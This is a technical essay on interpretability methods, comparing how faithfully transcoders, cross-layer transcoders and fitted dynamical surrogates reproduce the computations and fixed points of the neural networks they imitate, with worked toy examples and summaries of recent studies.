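A language model passes each token through a fixed sequence of different layers, so most replacement models have no fixed points. Fitted dynamical models can still make much the same kinds of errors as replacement models.

| Fitted dynamical model | Replacement model |
|---|---|
| Recorded activity | MLP outputs |
| Inferred input | Error terms and fixed attention patterns |
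| Spurious fixed point | A feature or path that the original does not use |
| Missing fixed point | A step in the original that the replacement leaves out |
| Wrong Jacobian at a fixed point | Wrong response to a small change in activity on a given prompt |

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a replacement's responses to perturbations match the original's.

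A network with two units shows how a perfect imitation can be unfaithful. Suppose the original computes the absolute value of x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. If the data contain only positive x, the replacement y = x matches every output and has the correct derivative, 1, at every data point. But at x = −2, ReLU gives 0 and the replacement gives −2.

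The second unit, ReLU(−x), outputs zero for all the data, so the outputs, their derivatives and small perturbations don't reveal it. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 has the same effect on both models, but lowering it to −2 has different effects. Recording only one side of the flip-flop creates the same problem. Anyone who can inspect the original will see the second unit, but in a large network researchers may not know which inputs would activate such a unit.

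### A feature that memorises one example

Unfaithful features can also appear where the data are plentiful. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in a list. A transcoder trained on data with both positive and negative values recovered the original network's units almost exactly.

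Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 percent of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded specifically to p and produced p as its output. The original model treats p like any other input, so this feature is the counterpart of a spurious fixed point.

The sparsity penalty explains why the feature appears. A faithful transcoder needs three active features to handle p, one for each nonzero entry. If each has output weight 1 and activity 1, the penalty without the constant λ is 3 tanh(c). A single feature that produces p has an output vector of length √3, so its penalty is tanh(1.73c), which is lower for every positive c. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

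In this case, derivatives reveal the error. Suppose the memorising feature is

p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and no other feature is active at p. The output there is exactly right. But if x₁ falls by 0.1, all three outputs fall by 0.1, whereas in the original only the first one does.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original. Estimating this difference with random vectors during training takes little compute. The penalty removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly wrong. It would not help in the positive-only example, where the derivatives already match. Olah also warns that a transcoder could reduce the penalty artificially by adding features that have large weights but are barely active. In real networks, where one neuron may serve several features, Olah does not expect a perfect match between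 Jacobians to be desirable.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Training can also favor unfaithful cross-layer transcoders because they can incur a smaller penalty. Suppose the original model's first layer computes e = ReLU(x), its second computes i = ReLU(e), and x is always 0 or 1. A faithful replacement uses one feature for each step and incurs a penalty of 2 tanh(c) when x = 1. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single first-layer feature that writes both e and i. The length of that feature's output weights is √2, so its penalty is only tanh(1.41c).

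The two replacements make identical predictions on the data, but in the second one i does not depend on e. If a researcher sets e to zero after the first layer of the original network, i disappears. The second replacement wrongly predicts that i will stay the same.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this error in a network that computes a Boolean function by a known mechanism. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations while matching the network's behaviour.

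Ameisen and colleagues had pointed out the risk themselves. They gave their model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. This simplification is useful if the later features only repeat the first. But the graph from the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

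Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe an open-source library that supports both kinds of transcoder, so researchers can compare them on the same prompt. If the two graphs disagree, only an experiment on the original network can show which is right. Transcoders are trained to keep few features active, which can hide real intermediate steps, much as a small latent space can hide the stages of a feedforward chain.

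### Testing transcoders against known units

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories to measure how well transcoders recover true units. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but for each token only the eight most active could contribute to the output, which forced the neurons to specialise. A language model then wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the neurons of an ordinary network with the same prediction error.

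They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. The transcoder predicted the MLP output with 1 percent error, compared with 3.8 percent for the autoencoder. For each true neuron, they found the feature with the most similar output weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match.

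The transcoder did clearly better, but its matches to the MLP's neurons still averaged only 0.709, even though it had the same form, size and sparsity as the MLP and could have copied it exactly. That average could mean that most matches were mediocre, or that some neurons matched perfectly and others not at all. Rarely active neurons contribute little to the error, so a transcoder can miss them and still predict the output well.

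Another experiment replaced the same MLP with an ordinary one that had 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. The replacement's error was 7.8 percent, which Korznikov and colleagues consider a faithful approximation. Yet a typical neuron in the smaller network combined the roles of about 150 of the original neurons. A list of the smaller network's neurons would therefore be a poor guide to the neurons in the original.

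### Which features match ordinary language models

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model in advance, but researchers can compare a transcoder with the neurons and Jacobian of the MLP it imitates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) did this for 13 public transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output weights. These features typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers.

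In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone gave about the same value, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. The other features help predict the MLP's output, but they contribute little to matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

They also trained pairs of transcoders on the same network, changing only the random starting weights. Of the roughly 256,000 features in each transcoder, only about 20,400 had a close match in the other, and about 12,600 of those were neuron-like. Increasing the size to a million features raised the number of matches only to about 22,000. Most of the features therefore depended on the starting weights.

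Shabalin and Piotrowski's simplest alternative keeps the most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Ameisen and colleagues had found that this worked worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but after they added a learned linear correction, the neurons preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Part of what transcoders reproduce must therefore matter little for those predictions.

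Some results favour transcoders. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while single neurons almost never did. A feature that combines several neurons may well represent something real. Low agreement between Jacobians does not rule this out, since, as Olah points out, a perfect match may not be desirable. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

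A clear label does not show that a feature is part of a computation the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores of feature interpretability do not distinguish trained networks from random ones. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so one of its features can respond consistently to a single word.

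### Two explanations of the same network

Even a perfect replacement can leave the choice of features open. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

One explanation is that h₁ counts the active inputs, h₂ detects when both are active, and the network computes "count minus twice both". Another is that h₁ − h₂ is a feature, "either", and the network computes "either minus both". The two formulas agree for all inputs, including values other than 0 and 1, so comparing outputs or Jacobians can't distinguish them.

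Interventions may also fail to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose both inputs are 1 and a researcher sets "both" to 0. In the first explanation, the count stays at 2, so the output should be 2. In the second, "either" stays at 1, so the output should be 1. Each prediction is correct, because the second intervention also changes h₁ from 2 to 1. Since each explanation passes its own test, the tests don't show whether the network computes "either".

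The explanations differ only by a linear change of coordinates, which would not affect the number of fixed points in a dynamical model or their time constants. Claims about fixed points therefore avoid an ambiguity in claims about which features a network uses. Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the neurons are the true units, but the assumption fails if the network spreads a concept over many neurons.

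### Perturbing the original network

An attribution graph predicts what will happen if a researcher changes a feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, gives a well-known example, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a Texas feature leading to the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the original model and added one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state, but not that the graph was right about every other feature.

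Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Some of this agreement is almost automatic because, with fixed attention patterns, a feature's direct effect on the next one is a known linear sum in both models. The test is therefore informative mainly about the steps after the first.

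The researchers also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. The local replacement matched the directions of the changes better than their sizes, and the errors in size were greatest for the largest transcoders.

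In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features and chose the layer where this had the greatest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. These experiments support the main paths in the graphs but provide much less evidence about the exact strength of each connection.

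A replacement model that matched the original's outputs more often would still need such tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same most likely token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why one kind of circuit was absent from the results for this model. The high agreement makes a poor decomposition less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a replacement can produce the same token through different computations.

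### Surrogates that have fixed points

Researchers can also fit a dynamical model to the activity of an artificial recurrent network, as in the teacher-student tests. Such a surrogate has fixed points, and the original's update rule F makes it possible to check them. If the surrogate has a fixed point z*, its readout predicts a state ĥ = g(z*) for the original. The researcher can run the original for one step from ĥ, with the same input u, and compute

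r = F(ĥ, u) − ĥ

If r is zero, ĥ is a fixed point of the original. If r is small but not zero, a linear approximation puts the nearest fixed point at about ĥ + (I − J)⁻¹r, where J is the original's Jacobian at ĥ. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, an r of 0.01 implies a fixed point about 0.02 away. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, the same r implies a distance of 10, which is too far for the linear approximation to be reliable. A small r is therefore weak evidence of a nearby fixed point in slow directions, including those of a suspected line attractor. A better test is to search numerically for fixed points of the original, starting from ĥ, and compare any that are found with the surrogate's.

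This check requires a surrogate that predicts the activity of every unit. If the surrogate was fitted to only some units, ĥ does not specify a complete state.

Fitting a surrogate to activity across layers is riskier, because it treats depth as time even though each layer has its own weights. Suppose three successive layers add 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to a single number that starts at 0. The states are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the rule

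x_{ℓ+1} = 0.5x_ℓ + 1

reproduces them exactly. The rule has a stable fixed point at 2, where disturbances halve at every step. In the original, a disturbance of 0.1 after the first layer is still 0.1 after the last. No layer has a fixed point either, since each adds something other than zero. The surrogate has mistaken shrinking updates for attraction to a point.

Data from other starting values would expose this error. Starting from 1, the original reaches 2.75 and the surrogate 1.875. But a more flexible surrogate could also fit those data, for example by using an extra latent variable to track depth. The problem does not arise in networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, because the block itself is an update rule with its own fixed points.

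### Reading fixed points from a reasoning model

The hierarchical reasoning model is a neural network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a latent state, z_{i+1} = F(z_i, x), where x encodes the puzzle and stays constant. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied its behaviour on Sudoku puzzles by running the network itself, without a replacement model.

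The network's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point. Changing a weight θ then moves the fixed point z* by

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

The method saves computation by leaving out the factor (I − J)⁻¹. This approximation is accurate only if disturbances almost vanish in a single update. The omitted factor is about 1.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1, but 10 along one with eigenvalue 0.9.

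Ren and Liu found that the assumption often fails on easy puzzles. On very hard puzzles like those in training, the network kept a correct solution once it had found one. When only one row or one cell was blank, the solution remained stable only about 75 percent of the time, and the network sometimes found the answer and then changed it. Adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

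With the same weights, the solution is therefore a fixed point for some puzzles but not for others. A surrogate fitted only to successful runs on hard puzzles could easily predict a stable solution for easy ones too. Running the original network on an easy puzzle tests that prediction directly.

On some hard puzzles, the state settled near a wrong answer. For one such puzzle, Ren and Liu restarted the network from many states on a plane through the latent space. The network reached the correct solution in one or two updates when it started closer to that solution, but when it started closer to the wrong answer, it stayed nearby for many updates or never left. Ren and Liu call such wrong answers "spurious fixed points", but they belong to the source network, so they are not spurious in the sense used for fitted models.

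Some of them may not be stable fixed points either. The network's updates are deterministic and the puzzle doesn't change, so a state in the basin of attraction of a stable fixed point can't leave it. In the runs that lingered near a wrong answer before finding the right one, the state was probably near a slow point or a saddle. Minimising |F(z, x) − z|² and calculating the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the resulting points would distinguish these cases, but Ren and Liu relied mainly on trajectories and two-dimensional plots.

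If wrong attractors cause many of the failures, changing the network's path should help. Relabelling the digits gives an equivalent puzzle that the network processes as new. A majority vote that included nine relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent. Combining this with the easier training puzzles and votes from ten stages of training raised it to 96.9 percent. These gains are consistent with wrong attractors causing many of the failures, but voting can also help when errors have other causes.

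Ren and Liu also tried to explain where the wrong attractors come from. They counted repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the network's answers. In their example, the count was at a shallow local minimum near the wrong attractor and rose slightly before falling to zero at the correct solution. This suggests that the network moves toward answers with fewer conflicts, but they consider it premature to say that it minimises the count. An energy function based on this count would be a replacement model, and researchers could test it by checking whether its other local minima are fixed points of the network.
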